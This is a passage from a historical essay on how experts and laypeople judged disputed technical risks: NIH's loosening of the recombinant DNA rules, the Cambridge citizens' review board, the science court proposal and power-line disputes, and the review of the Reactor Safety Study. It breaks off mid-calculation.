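NIH first relaxed the guidelines substantially in December 1978, when it lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted those it considered safest. It then revised the rules about every three months. By August 1982 it had exempted many more experiments, lowered the remaining containment levels again and dropped many requirements for prior approval.

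Work on loosening the rules began before some of the evidence about the risks was available. According to Talbot's chronology, the committee was drafting looser rules in the spring of 1977, before Falmouth. The first big relaxation came before the polyoma papers, and NIH did not publish a plan for assessing the risks until 1979. But some important evidence came from outside the official programme. In 1977 biologists discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a random piece of animal DNA was unlikely to make a working protein in *E. coli*. This reduced one of the main worries about putting unsorted DNA into bacteria.

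Experience also counted as evidence. Talbot wrote that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms in over ten years without any demonstrated harm. If *n* independent trials produce no accident, the accident rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so three million organisms without an accident would put the rate below about one in a million. But this works only if people would have noticed the harm, and a cancer might take decades to appear. There was also the least evidence about the most dangerous experiments, because the rules had prevented them or confined them to the best laboratories.

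Political pressure also favoured relaxing the rules. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, and cities began to make their own rules, among them Cambridge, Massachusetts, after a review by a panel of residents. None of the bills reached the floor of either house. Peterson attributes this partly to disagreement in Congress and partly to lobbying by scientists who wanted NIH to stay in charge. Wright uses blunter terms in the table of contents of *Molecular Politics*, a history of the period, which lists one chapter on "defusing the controversy" and another on "derailing legislation". The threat of a law gave scientists a reason to publicise reassuring evidence quickly, whether or not it was sound.

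In late 1979 a Harvard microbiologist on NIH's own committee objected to a vote to exempt most work with K-12. He pointed out that weakened strains had survived in human volunteers better than expected, and that nobody had tested whether they passed plasmids to the most common bacteria in the gut.

He also complained about a discussion of foot-and-mouth disease, a devastating infection of cattle. Scientists from the government laboratory that studied the virus had asked for an exemption to send pieces of its DNA to a company in California. None of them mentioned that the disease had broken out near their laboratory the year before. The committee learned this from Sheldon Krimsky, a member who was not a biologist, but only after it had voted, and the exemption went ahead.

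Evidence seems to best explain why NIH loosened its rules, since nearly everything biologists learned after 1975 made K-12 look safer. Impatience and fear of legislation better explain how fast NIH loosened them and why it did not wait for answers to the remaining questions.

### Who was missing from Asilomar

In his 1982 history of the controversy, Krimsky criticised the choice of participants, the unclear decision-making, the narrow agenda, the absence of the public and the handling of dissent. He suggested that the organisers could have asked specialists in infectious disease and public health for nominations, issued an open call for papers and included workplace safety groups. He admitted that a more open process might have got out of control. Wright argues that scientists used the process to keep governing themselves at the expense of democratic values.

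Fredrickson argues that it is unfair to judge Asilomar by what happened later, whether that is the absence of accidents or the medical benefits. He is right if the question is whether the participants behaved reasonably, but an official who wants to know whether such a meeting finds the truth has to look at what happened later. Later evidence showed that the participants had overestimated the danger of K-12, but they had also set up a way to correct the mistake. As their statement recommended, the rules started strict and changed with the evidence.

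Insularity may have made those at Asilomar more fearful, although insiders are usually accused of going easy on themselves. Anderson later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad" because so few had ever handled dangerous germs, and Kourilsky regretted the lack of ecologists. More specialists in infection might have reached the Falmouth conclusion two years earlier and spared many laboratories unnecessary precautions. More members of the public would not have settled how risky the work was, but they could have reopened the question of whether people wanted the technology at all, which Baltimore had ruled out.

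Peterson accepts Asilomar as a model for assessing risks in a field too new to have a track record, but rejects it as a way for a society to decide whether to develop a technology. Some later commentators add that the approach could work again only where few scientists are involved and nobody yet has money at stake. Even in 1975, the second condition would not hold for much longer, since Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976.

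The argument was still unsettled at the fiftieth anniversary. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), from Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute in Philadelphia, opens with Berg unwilling to answer when asked whether he regretted speaking out. *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a Distillations podcast released the same month, asks whether the scientists had a responsibility to consider how others might use their work. The organisers had kept biological weapons, the gravest form of that question, off the agenda. One of the five Soviet participants, the chemist Alexander Bayev, told the meeting that he and his colleagues agreed with its conclusions. His government was then running a large, secret biological weapons programme, which would breach a treaty that came into force a month later.

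## A panel of residents: recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on how to do recombinant DNA research without consulting the people who lived beside the laboratories. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), halted part of the work. It asked a group of residents, none of whom did biological research, to consider whether the work was safe.

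### Harvard's plan reaches the city council

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second strictest of the four federal containment levels. In February 1976 it announced in a local newspaper's classified advertisements that it would renovate space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids". The notice did not mention recombinant DNA. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the plan then became an issue in city politics. Some Harvard biologists objected to having the laboratory in their building, and worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to a university meeting about it. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve a parking problem. On 8 June a Boston weekly ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", and a secretary of Vellucci's noticed it.

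The council held public hearings on 23 June and 7 July. Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) reproduces parts of the testimony. Maxine Singer, who had helped organise Asilomar, brought the federal guidelines, which NIH released on the day of the first hearing. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist, testified that nobody had ever made a dangerous organism with recombinant DNA, and that the risk was smaller than that of crossing the street. Ruth Hubbard, a Harvard biologist, and Jonathan King of MIT took the other side. King said that people in MIT's laboratories got sick, and compared the guidelines to safety rules for tobacco written by the tobacco industry.

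Vellucci asked for a guarantee of zero risk, which no honest scientist could give. A councillor, David Clem, asked Ptashne what he would do if he did produce a dangerous organism, and complained that Ptashne had not answered. Clem later explained that he could not evaluate the scientific risk, so he had looked at how scientists had written the guidelines. He told Singer that people with a stake in an activity should not regulate it. Clem had given up on one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, the experts' arguments, and turned to another, their interests. Those interests gave him a reason to want another opinion, but he couldn't learn from them how dangerous the work was.

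Vellucci first proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA work in the city. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, James Watson and Paul Berg both wrote to him because they feared a complete ban. He then settled for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, which the council approved 5 to 4 on 7 July. Some later accounts say it covered all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written at the time by local activists, says it covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories.

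Science for the People thought this was the wrong line to draw. If NIH's untested ranking of experiments was wrong, the permitted work put residents at greater risk, because it was done with almost no physical barriers. The group also complained that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers for both sides at both hearings. It wanted a national moratorium on joining genes from organisms that do not exchange genes in nature.

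### Why the city chose residents

The council also voted to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and left its design to the city manager, James Sullivan. In a letter of 6 August (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained why he had rejected two obvious designs.

Some people had wanted a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. Sullivan thought the supporters and opponents would take up fixed positions and spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. Others had wanted a board of biologists and geneticists. He rejected this because disagreement among scientists was the only reason the city had the problem, and it would be extremely hard to find knowledgeable scientists who had not already made up their minds. He also mentioned the problem of scientists controlling experiments in which they had an interest. He therefore telephoned or wrote to residents "from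 different walks of life" and different parts of the city.

Accounts differ on how many people served on the board. Sullivan appointed nine, including the chair, Francis Comunale, who was also the acting health commissioner, to whom the board would report. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, write that Comunale gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. That left eight voting members, half of them women. *Distillations* gives seven, but Dalton also counted eight in *DNA, Eventually*, a report on the night the council received the board's findings. By then Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, was chair.

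The other members included a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital's board of directors, a former councillor and a public health nurse. John Brusch, a doctor certified in infectious diseases, was also a member, so this panel of laypeople had some of the expertise that was scarce at Asilomar. Sheldon Krimsky, then at Tufts University, was not obviously neutral, as Scheffler describes him as aligned with Science for the People.

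Sullivan kept the board's task narrow. It had to consider whether P3 research might harm public health within the city, and to review the federal guidelines, the containment methods, the monitoring and the plans for accidents. The board could only advise, but it could ask the universities for documents and, with Sullivan's approval, hire scientific consultants.

### A hundred hours

The board usually met twice a week for more than four months. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. Members also visited laboratories and held a mock trial, in which supporters and opponents of the research questioned each other before the members, who acted as the jury. Sullivan had kept partisans off the board, but they testified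 at length as witnesses.

Scheffler reports that the board wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city, which put the burden of proof on the scientists. If the members had applied that standard literally, they would probably have had to recommend a ban. The evidence was not yet available, since the specialists in infection did not meet at Falmouth until six months after the board finished, and NIH's experiments with mice were more than two years away. The members seem to have accepted extra precautions instead of proof.

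The panel sent its report to the health commissioner on 21 December 1976, and the council received it on 5 January. The panel unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the federal guidelines, with additions. One member told an interviewer that reaching agreement had been like jurors wearing one another out, so the unanimity is weaker evidence of real agreement than it appears.

The council had meanwhile extended the moratorium by three months, and it added another 30 days to consider the report. It voted on 7 February 1977. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Vellucci proposed a total ban, lost, and then joined the other eight councillors in a unanimous vote for the board's terms. Vellucci filed an affidavit to record his opposition. Ackermann said that the city could not stop the research, because scientists barred from their laboratories would "do it in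 their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb.

### What the city added to the federal rules

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) adopted the federal guidelines and changed them in these ways:

| | Federal guidelines | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Researchers with NIH funding | Everyone in the city, including companies |
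| Penalty | Loss of funding | $200 a day, and possible closure of the laboratory |
| Bacteria used in P3 laboratories | Ordinary K-12 for some experiments | At least EK2, the specially weakened kind |
| Experiments needing more than P3 and EK2 | Mostly allowed with stronger containment | Banned |
| Local oversight | A committee at each institution | The same, with a technician and an outside resident on it, and a city committee above it |
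| When NIH lowered the containment for an experiment | The lower level applied | The city committee had to approve the change |

Institutions also had to write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff. They had to check that their bacterial strains were pure, test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and report to the city any unusual illness among workers. They had to try to find out whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines. P2 and P3 premises had to be free of rodents and insects, which mattered because Harvard was putting its laboratory in an old building with an insect problem.

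The ban ruled out Berg's shelved experiment in Cambridge, because both combinations NIH accepted for it, P4 with EK2 and P3 with EK3, exceeded the city's limit.

Several of the additions concerned people whom the biologists at Asilomar had barely discussed. In the spring of 1976 the MIT chapter of Science for the People had surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others about safety, and drew attention to poor training, the lack of occupational health services and the need to enforce safety rules. The board's additions dealt with much of this. The board also asked the federal government to keep a national register of people who worked with recombinant DNA. Krimsky explained that some harms might take years to appear, and that nobody could do the long-term studies needed to find them without a register. His reasoning also points to a weakness in later claims that years of research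 had done no visible harm.

### Praise from both sides

George Wald, who opposed the research, told Dalton that the board had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself". Matthew Meselson, a biochemist and department chair at Harvard who supported the research, was also impressed. His one reservation was the rule requiring EK2 bacteria in P3 laboratories, and he thought the board's precautions would be enough even for P4 experiments. Hayes replied that NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the rule gave extra protection with little trouble for researchers.

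Some researchers found the city's restrictions burdensome. David Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city had forbidden experiments NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." The city's new health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, admitted that he knew of no other place with such prohibitions, but he thought that if biologists lacked safe enough organisms, they had a reason to create them. Chira reports in *Red Tape and DNA* that many Harvard professors bitterly resented the moratorium. In the spring of 1977, researchers at the University of California made a discovery that workers in one Harvard laboratory said they could have pursued themselves.

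### Whether residents could judge the biology

The board did not have to estimate the risk from scratch, which would have taken more molecular biology than lay people can learn in four months. Krimsky writes that members noticed how many assurances rested on analogy, evolutionary theory or extrapolation from a little data, and that some doubted whether the results of tests under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory. He was praising a board he had served on, but the history of the guidelines supports his account, since in 1976 nobody had yet tested whether tumour-virus DNA in K-12 could infect an animal.

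The board recognised a gap in the evidence but relied on other groups' work when deciding what to do about it. Hayes said that the board had taken its extra rules from other groups' reports, and that the EK2 requirement came from a University of Michigan study. Later research on K-12 suggests that much of this extra containment was unnecessary. But the specialists at NIH had also overestimated the danger, so this is a weak argument for leaving the decision to them.

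A more worrying possibility is that one side won because it was better prepared. Harvard and MIT researchers ran a publicity campaign during the moratorium, with public debates, laboratory tours and street stalls. The Harvard Crimson's *The Curious Idle Cluster by Booths* describes a market in July where ten professors and graduate students staffed the stall supporting the research. Cambridge Day, a local news site, looking back in June 2026, concluded that the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument, but added that the existing data supported them. Goldman warns that a novice may have trouble telling those two advantages apart.

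Still, the opponents, who included Wald, Hubbard and King, were hardly outmatched. Park and Thacher, who distrusted Harvard, credit the board's critical attitude partly to the opposing experts and technicians it heard. A smooth speaker also finds it harder to sway listeners over 75 hours of testimony than in one evening. The universities got permission for their P3 research, but on terms they had not wanted. If polished speaking had decided the matter, the board would more likely have adopted the federal guidelines unchanged.

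The complaint about the board's remit is harder to answer. King had told the council that the choice of pipette was a scientific issue, but that whether to do the research at all was a matter of social policy. The board had no authority to consider that question. In its report, it acknowledged that the "profound philosophical issues" went beyond its task, and argued that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify risks to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". Park and Thacher wanted the board to ask who would gain from genetic engineering and who would lose, though they conceded that it would have been bizarre for the board to widen its own inquiry. The debate also had an omission in common with Asilomar: the Harvard geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA in those years, has since complained that it was almost entirely about accidents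 and ignored deliberate misuse.

The usual defence of the board's focus on safety is that a city has legal power over public health but not over the future of genetics. Wald, who regretted the narrow focus, said at a national forum that March that people turned to safety with relief because it was a smaller subject and easier to handle. Both points explain the board's focus, but they leave King's question unanswered, and no other public body in Cambridge took it up.

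The board found terms that most people could accept without settling the dispute about risk, much as the biologists at Asilomar had done by matching containment to risk. It made no measurements, and Wald was still explaining his opposition to the research on the night he praised the board's work. The evidence that later reassured most biologists came from the Falmouth meeting and laboratory experiments. But the board had probably changed what would have happened if the evidence had shown the research to be dangerous, because the city could now inspect a laboratory and close it.

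### The laboratory and the companies

Harvard did build its laboratory, as the student newspaper's coverage from 1978 shows, although Distillations reports that it never did. *Cambridge Biohazards Group Inspects Recently Constructed DNA Laboratory* (Chira, 1978) reports that members of the city's new biohazards committee toured the finished $600,000 laboratory on 10 October. *A Scientific Race* (Gil, 1978) describes two research teams starting work there on Halloween. One, under Walter Gilbert, was trying to make bacteria produce insulin and had been using MIT's P3 laboratory until then. Harvard had planned to finish in June 1977, and *DNA Lab Completion Postponed* (Dahl, 1977) attributes much of the delay to renovations in the rest of the building. The moratorium held up MIT more, which already had P3 laboratories.

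The city's oversight soon weakened. By the spring of 1979 the biohazards committee had lost so many members that its chair doubted it could legally enforce anything. In 1980 a new biotechnology company, Biogen, wrote to ask about opening a laboratory, and city officials discovered that a 1978 ordinance had repealed the recombinant DNA rules by mistake.

The council revived the review board that November to study commercial production, which might involve thousands of litres of bacteria, whereas university research usually involved ten or fewer. The board learned that some buildings near Biogen's site used wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which were notorious for leaking into basements. The pipes came up only because people who knew the neighbourhood asked about them. A physical barrier inside the laboratory would have done little about such a leak. Biogen agreed to sterilise its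 waste before it reached the sewers.

Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but it objected to having to get a new permit every year, because the city might then close a plant that had cost millions. The two sides agreed on an annual inspection, and in April 1981 the council passed a revised ordinance by 8 votes to 1, with Vellucci against. Another company, Genetics Institute, had tried to avoid the city's rules by going to neighbouring Somerville, which had none. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, and the aldermen would not issue a permit. The company moved first to Boston and then, in 1982, to Cambridge.

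That June, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink while the company was seeking permission for a larger plant. Biogen's president had to answer to city officials and sample water from the sewers himself. But no resident came to the hearings to oppose the plant, and the company got it. Vellucci attended the plant's opening and joked about the taxes the company would pay.

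According to Cambridge Day, 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in the city, and recombinant DNA has caused no known public health crisis there or anywhere else. Scheffler argues that local rules helped the industry grow because investors could predict what a city would require. Biogen's internal papers partly support this, describing Cambridge as a place where the battle was over while the surrounding towns were still uncertain. But they also describe being close to MIT or Harvard as key, and companies in California grew quickly under looser local rules. The universities probably explain most of Cambridge's success, and the ordinance some of the rest.

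## Making opposed experts answer each other: the science court and the reactor safety review

While the Cambridge review board was holding its mock trial over recombinant DNA, a White House task force was proposing a similar procedure for the whole country. In this adversary hearing, which journalists called the science court, opposed experts would argue and question each other before neutral judges. It never heard a public dispute. Meanwhile, the government's nuclear regulator tried a less ambitious approach, putting critics and defenders of a disputed risk estimate on one committee to write a report together. Four months after they finished it, the regulator disowned the estimate's best-known claims.

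### Kantrowitz's design

In a 1967 article in *Science*, Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, argued that officials often had to make "mixed decisions", part scientific and part political or moral, before scientists had agreed on the science. Officials usually turned to advisory committees, which Kantrowitz distrusted because members often arrived with their minds made up and did not have to answer to the public. *Science Court*, a law review history of the idea (Jurs 2010), lists his three remedies: separating the scientific questions from the rest, letting nobody be both advocate and judge, and publishing the result. In 1975 Kantrowitz added cross-examination and a standing group of distinguished scientists to serve as judges.

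Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, had reached nearly the same idea by studying the disputes over nuclear power and fluoridated water. He thought that the experts talked past each other, and that their rhetoric hid how much they agreed on. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls sending his analysis to Hans Bethe, who suggested that he contact Kantrowitz. The Ford administration set up the task force in 1976 with Kantrowitz as chair, and he brought Mazur in. That August they published a design, which worked like this:

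1. The organisers choose a pending public decision that depends on disputed technical facts.
2. Each side gets an advocate, called a case manager. Interested groups apply for the job, and the organisers choose among them much as an agency chooses a contractor.
3. A referee collects statements of fact from each side, with the evidence for them, and asks the other side to accept or challenge each one. The referee then tries to settle the challenges, often by finding better wording.
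4. The advocates argue over the remaining statements and cross-examine each other. The judges are scientists from neighbouring fields, who can follow the argument but have no part in the dispute.
5. The judges publish the statements that both sides accepted, their findings on the others, and a list of points on which the evidence allows no finding.

The judges would not recommend policies. Kantrowitz explained in *Science Court Experiment* (1977) that their findings would stand only until new evidence appeared.

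Goldman worries that a novice may mistake the quicker talker for the better expert. In theory, a judge trained in a neighbouring science should be harder to fool.

About 250 people met in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976 to discuss the plan. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its best-known critic, ended up endorsing a trial run. By January, the leaders of 28 scientific societies had done the same. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, and the new administration had other priorities.

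### Mazur tries out the referee's job

The design depended on the referee, who had no power to make hostile experts cooperate. To find out whether anyone could do the job, Mazur tried it in a dispute over a proposed 765-kilovolt power line in upstate New York. He later described the trial in a chapter written with Marino and Becker, two of the experts he had refereed, in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*. The account comes from the referee and one of the two sides, although Mazur notes that he acted independently of Marino and Becker while refereeing.

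Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, had testified at state hearings that the line's electric and magnetic fields might harm people. Four other experts had argued that the fields were not hazardous. The dispute began in 1974, and three years later the two sides had still not compared their positions point by point. Mazur wrote to all six and asked them to help list the facts in dispute.

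Only Marino and Becker sent a list. It made three claims:

- Fields of this kind can cause biological effects in people.
- The fields around high-voltage lines are likely to do so.
- Nobody can show that any effect likely to occur is harmless.

Most of the experts on the other side replied that these claims were vague and untestable. "Biological effects" could mean almost anything. Refuting the first claim would require proving that the fields cannot affect people in any way. The second gave no standard for "likely", and refuting the third would require proving that no hazard exists.

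Mazur thought such claims were common in bitter disputes, especially from experts with few resources who were challenging an establishment, because a claim that nobody can refute is safe to defend. In another of his examples, an opponent of supersonic airliners wanted a science court to consider whether their exhaust would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent", a claim that even the smallest reduction would have made true.

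Marino and Becker rewrote their list after Mazur passed on the criticisms. They now claimed that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line of a specified design would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in four ways:

| Characteristic | Examples of what to measure |
|---|---|
| Growth | Changes in height and weight |
| Biological stress | Stress hormones, blood pressure, stomach and heart disorders |
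| Nervous system and circulation | Electrical activity of the brain and heart |
| Behaviour | Reaction time, short-term memory, coordination |

An opponent could refute this by showing that exposed and unexposed people differ no more than chance would produce. Two of the pro-line experts found the new list specific enough to say they disagreed with it. A third did not comment. The fourth thought it was still "almost impossible to judge", and asked for the strength of the field, the length of exposure and a complete list of measurements. Without these details, Marino and Becker could respond to any negative result by proposing something else to measure.

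The last of these requests was more important than Mazur's account suggests. The revised list names 18 measurements. If each has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, and they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60.

A study could well have seemed to support Marino and Becker even if the fields did nothing. The differences they predicted would also not necessarily have been harmful. Mazur had got them to replace a claim that no result could contradict with a testable one, but the new claim needed at least one more revision. He stopped there because he thought he had already shown that a referee could isolate the facts in dispute.

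The exchange of a few letters also cleared up a misunderstanding that had not come out in three years of public hearings. Marino and Becker had believed that one of their opponents thought weak fields could not have any biological effect, and they had written their first claim partly to answer that view. The expert told Mazur that this was not their position.

But the pro-line experts refused to go on to a hearing. One called the adversary approach "anti-science", and another dismissed Marino's arguments as sophistry. Some feared that a hearing would give those arguments undeserved credit, or that an untried court might "go wrong" and contradict established bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. Mazur thought they refused because their side was winning, so a debate was more likely to hurt them than help them. Both explanations may be true, since an expert who sincerely believes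 an opponent is talking nonsense also has a reason not to share a platform.

### The court that Minnesota never held

The science court's best chance of a real case came from a dispute over a different power line. Two electricity cooperatives planned to run a 400-kilovolt line across about 170 miles of western Minnesota. Federal agencies had refused to let it follow the interstate highways, where it would be unsightly, and state agencies had ruled out wildlife areas. That left farmland, and in places the line would cross fields diagonally.

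After Rudy Perpich became governor in December 1976, his staff sorted the farmers' complaints into compensation, legal procedure, and health and safety. They thought the courts and the legislature should deal with the first two, and in March 1977 Perpich proposed a science court for health and safety. According to Physics Today's *DOE uses science-court concept; Minnesota does not* (1978), officials at the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to pay for it.

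The two sides then took turns accepting and refusing. Helland (1978), in *Chronology of Power Line Controversy*, kept a record for the state legislature:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 November 1977 | Opponents of the line accept a science court without a halt to construction |
| 30 November | The cooperatives refuse and suggest a scientific advisory committee |
| 15 December | Opponents demand a science court by 1 January |
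| 19 December | Perpich announces that the cooperatives have agreed |
| 20 December | Opponents refuse unless construction stops |
| 17 January 1978 | Opponents stay away from a meeting to begin choosing case managers |

The demand for a moratorium on construction was reasonable. The state's supreme court had approved the line in September, and a report finished after the towers were up would have been unlikely to change anything. In January the cooperatives promised to correct any hazard that was found, even if that meant lowering the voltage or taking the line down, but the farmers had to decide whether to believe that the cooperatives would dismantle a line they had just built.

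They also wanted the court to consider whether anyone needed the line, whether it could go elsewhere, the use of state power to take their land, and the effects on farming. They wanted Perpich, not scientists, to be the judge. Rain, an American magazine, reported that more than 6,500 people gathered in the spring of 1978 to call for a court that would consider these wider questions and for a halt to construction. Perpich refused to widen the court's scope or to act as judge, and the court never met.

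Barry Casper, a physicist, and Paul Wellstone, a political scientist, interviewed the farmers and concluded that health had never been their main grievance. The farmers objected to giving up land, without their consent, for a public need they doubted existed. Casper and Wellstone thought the protesters had concentrated on health partly because they could raise it in environmental reviews, and partly because an uncertain danger helps organise a movement. One of Perpich's aides disagreed, saying that health and safety were by far the main issues people had raised. Casper was not neutral, since he ran for lieutenant governor on the power-line issue. But the farmers' demands support his view, because nothing they asked to add to the court's agenda was about health.

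Perpich had made up to 175 state troopers available to control the protests. Opponents shot out at least 9,500 insulators and brought down sixteen towers between 1978 and 1983, according to MNopedia's *Power Line Controversy*. The line began commercial operation on 1 August 1979.

Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, concluded from the Minnesota case that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions on which scientists disagree, but not once the dispute has become public. That would rule out most of the disputes Kantrowitz designed it to address.

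### The objections to a science court

Critics had predicted some of this trouble before Minnesota. Many argued that nobody can separate facts from values. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin thought it possible only for simple measurements, which rarely cause disputes. Mazur replied that a referee has to remove only the obvious policy preferences, and that values everyone shares can harmlessly stay in the wording. For example, a referee can separate the number of cancers a nuclear plant will cause from the number people should accept in exchange for its electricity. Mazur reports that he and Kantrowitz never had serious difficulty doing this, either in the New York dispute or in the hearings Kantrowitz held at universities on chemical waste at Love Canal and on missile defence.

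This is a good answer to Nelkin, but Casper had made a different objection, that choosing which factual questions to ask is itself a political act. The referee in New York could make a claim about health more precise, but could not reword it into a claim about who should lose their land. Kantrowitz was content to let a wider forum consider such matters, provided the science court kept to the facts. In Minnesota, though, the wider forums were the courts and the legislature, and the farmers had already lost in the state's highest court by the time they were deciding whether to take part in the science court.

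Other critics feared that a verdict would end debate on a question that should stay open. Less prominent scientists might hesitate to challenge such an authoritative court, and researchers with minority views might lose their funding. Kantrowitz answered that the findings would be advisory and provisional. Eugene Garfield, who founded a newspaper for scientists, doubted that this would be enough. In *Can a Science Court Settle Controversies Between Scientists?* (1989), he reprinted an earlier essay arguing that the court's verdicts might shut down debate if the public deferred to them, but that the court would be just another advisory panel if nobody did.

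Mazur's more radical answer was to get rid of the judges. He found that in every trial the experts disagreed about less than anyone had expected, and that nobody could resolve the remaining disagreements with the existing data, so judges could only have said that the data were insufficient. The useful result was a list of the facts both sides accepted and a shorter list of those they disputed, and a referee could produce both.

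He may have given up too much. A finding that nobody knows the answer can be useful to an official, because the burden of proof will then decide the case. It also carries more weight from a neutral panel than from two advocates, each of whom may have spent years claiming to know. Mazur's evidence also came from a few small trials, mostly in universities, where nobody's licence or land depended on the result.

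The objection that has held up best is that the stronger side has no reason to attend. In Mazur's experience, the side losing the policy fight always wanted a hearing, and the winning side had to be prodded into taking part. Field (1995), in *Which Scientist Do You Believe?*, adds that someone with a weak case has reason to prefer a judge who does not understand the subject. The Minnesota case suggests that even the losing side will stay away if the hearing cannot stop what it opposes.

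Kantrowitz answered that somebody must have the power to convene the court. The Department of Energy's predecessor had that power in the spring of 1977, when it used a similar procedure to compare eleven unconventional designs for fusion reactors. Advocates defended each design, critics looked for flaws, and a panel scored its physics, its technology and its appeal as a power plant. James Decker, who organised the review, was generally pleased. Some critics did not take the job seriously enough, but the participants mostly behaved more like scientists than lawyers, and critics sometimes changed sides when an advocate produced convincing evidence. This partly answers the complaint that adversaries care only about winning. But it was an easy case, because the agency controlled the research money and the public was not involved.

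In another dispute, the threat of a hearing seems to have been enough to produce agreement. In early 1977 the editor of a cancer journal proposed a science court on routine breast X-rays, and reported that the mere possibility of one had led the medical societies to agree on guidelines.

By 1993 Mazur thought the science court belonged in universities. A version survives at the University of Minnesota as an honours course called SciCourt, in which students argue a controversial case before a jury of citizens.

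### How the Reactor Safety Study worked

Perhaps the most visible dispute between scientists in the mid-1970s was over nuclear power. Hundreds signed a newspaper advertisement against it, and hundreds signed another in favour. No core of a commercial light-water reactor, the standard American type, had ever melted, so nobody could estimate the risk by counting accidents. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published an upper limit on the damage from a large accident, but did not think it possible to estimate how likely one was.

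In 1972 the commission began a study, led by MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, to fill that gap. One purpose was to advise Congress on the law that limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulating reactors in January 1975, published the final version that October as the Reactor Safety Study, report number WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and traces what could follow as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works back through the smaller failures that could cause it. The analyst adds the probabilities of the smaller failures if any one of them would be enough, and multiplies them if all must happen together. Adding is nearly exact when the probabilities are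 small.

Suppose that a reactor has two cooling pumps, that either can do the job alone, and that each fails once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000.

In this way an analyst can estimate the chance of an accident that nobody has ever seen from the failure rates of ordinary parts.

The multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose one pump failure in 100 has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as a fire in cables they share. Engineers call this a common cause failure. The chance of losing both pumps is then at least 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, ten times the first figure. The second pump adds much less protection than it appears to, for the same reason that Goldman's second expert adds little by copying the first.

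The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five. In its press release, the NRC put more emphasis on comparisons with other dangers. It said that a person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident, and that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

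Critics charged that the team's figures looked far more certain than they were. Even the government's own reactor regulators, commenting on a draft in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974), had told Rasmussen that they wanted better justification for the methods and results. Morris Udall, chairman of the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC with misgivings, particularly about the Executive Summary, the part that most people read. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a group to review the study.

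### Critics and defenders on one committee

Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired the group of seven. The NRC deliberately included past critics of the study, defenders and people who had not been involved. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, was one of the critics. Walter Loewenstein came from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body. The group was to judge the study rather than nuclear power itself, so it separated facts from policy much as Kantrowitz wanted.

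After a year of testimony, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that fault trees and event trees were sound methods. They called Rasmussen's study a conscientious and honest effort and wanted the NRC to use such analysis more widely. The study had already made reactors safer, because operators had dealt with a problem with certain valves that Rasmussen's team had found to be the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor.

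The numbers fared much worse. One of the worst examples concerned control rods, which shut a reactor down when they enter its core. Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the chance of losing all three is

(10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹².

If one failure in 100 involves all three, it is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, a million times higher. The team did not know which was closer to the truth, so it took the geometric mean:

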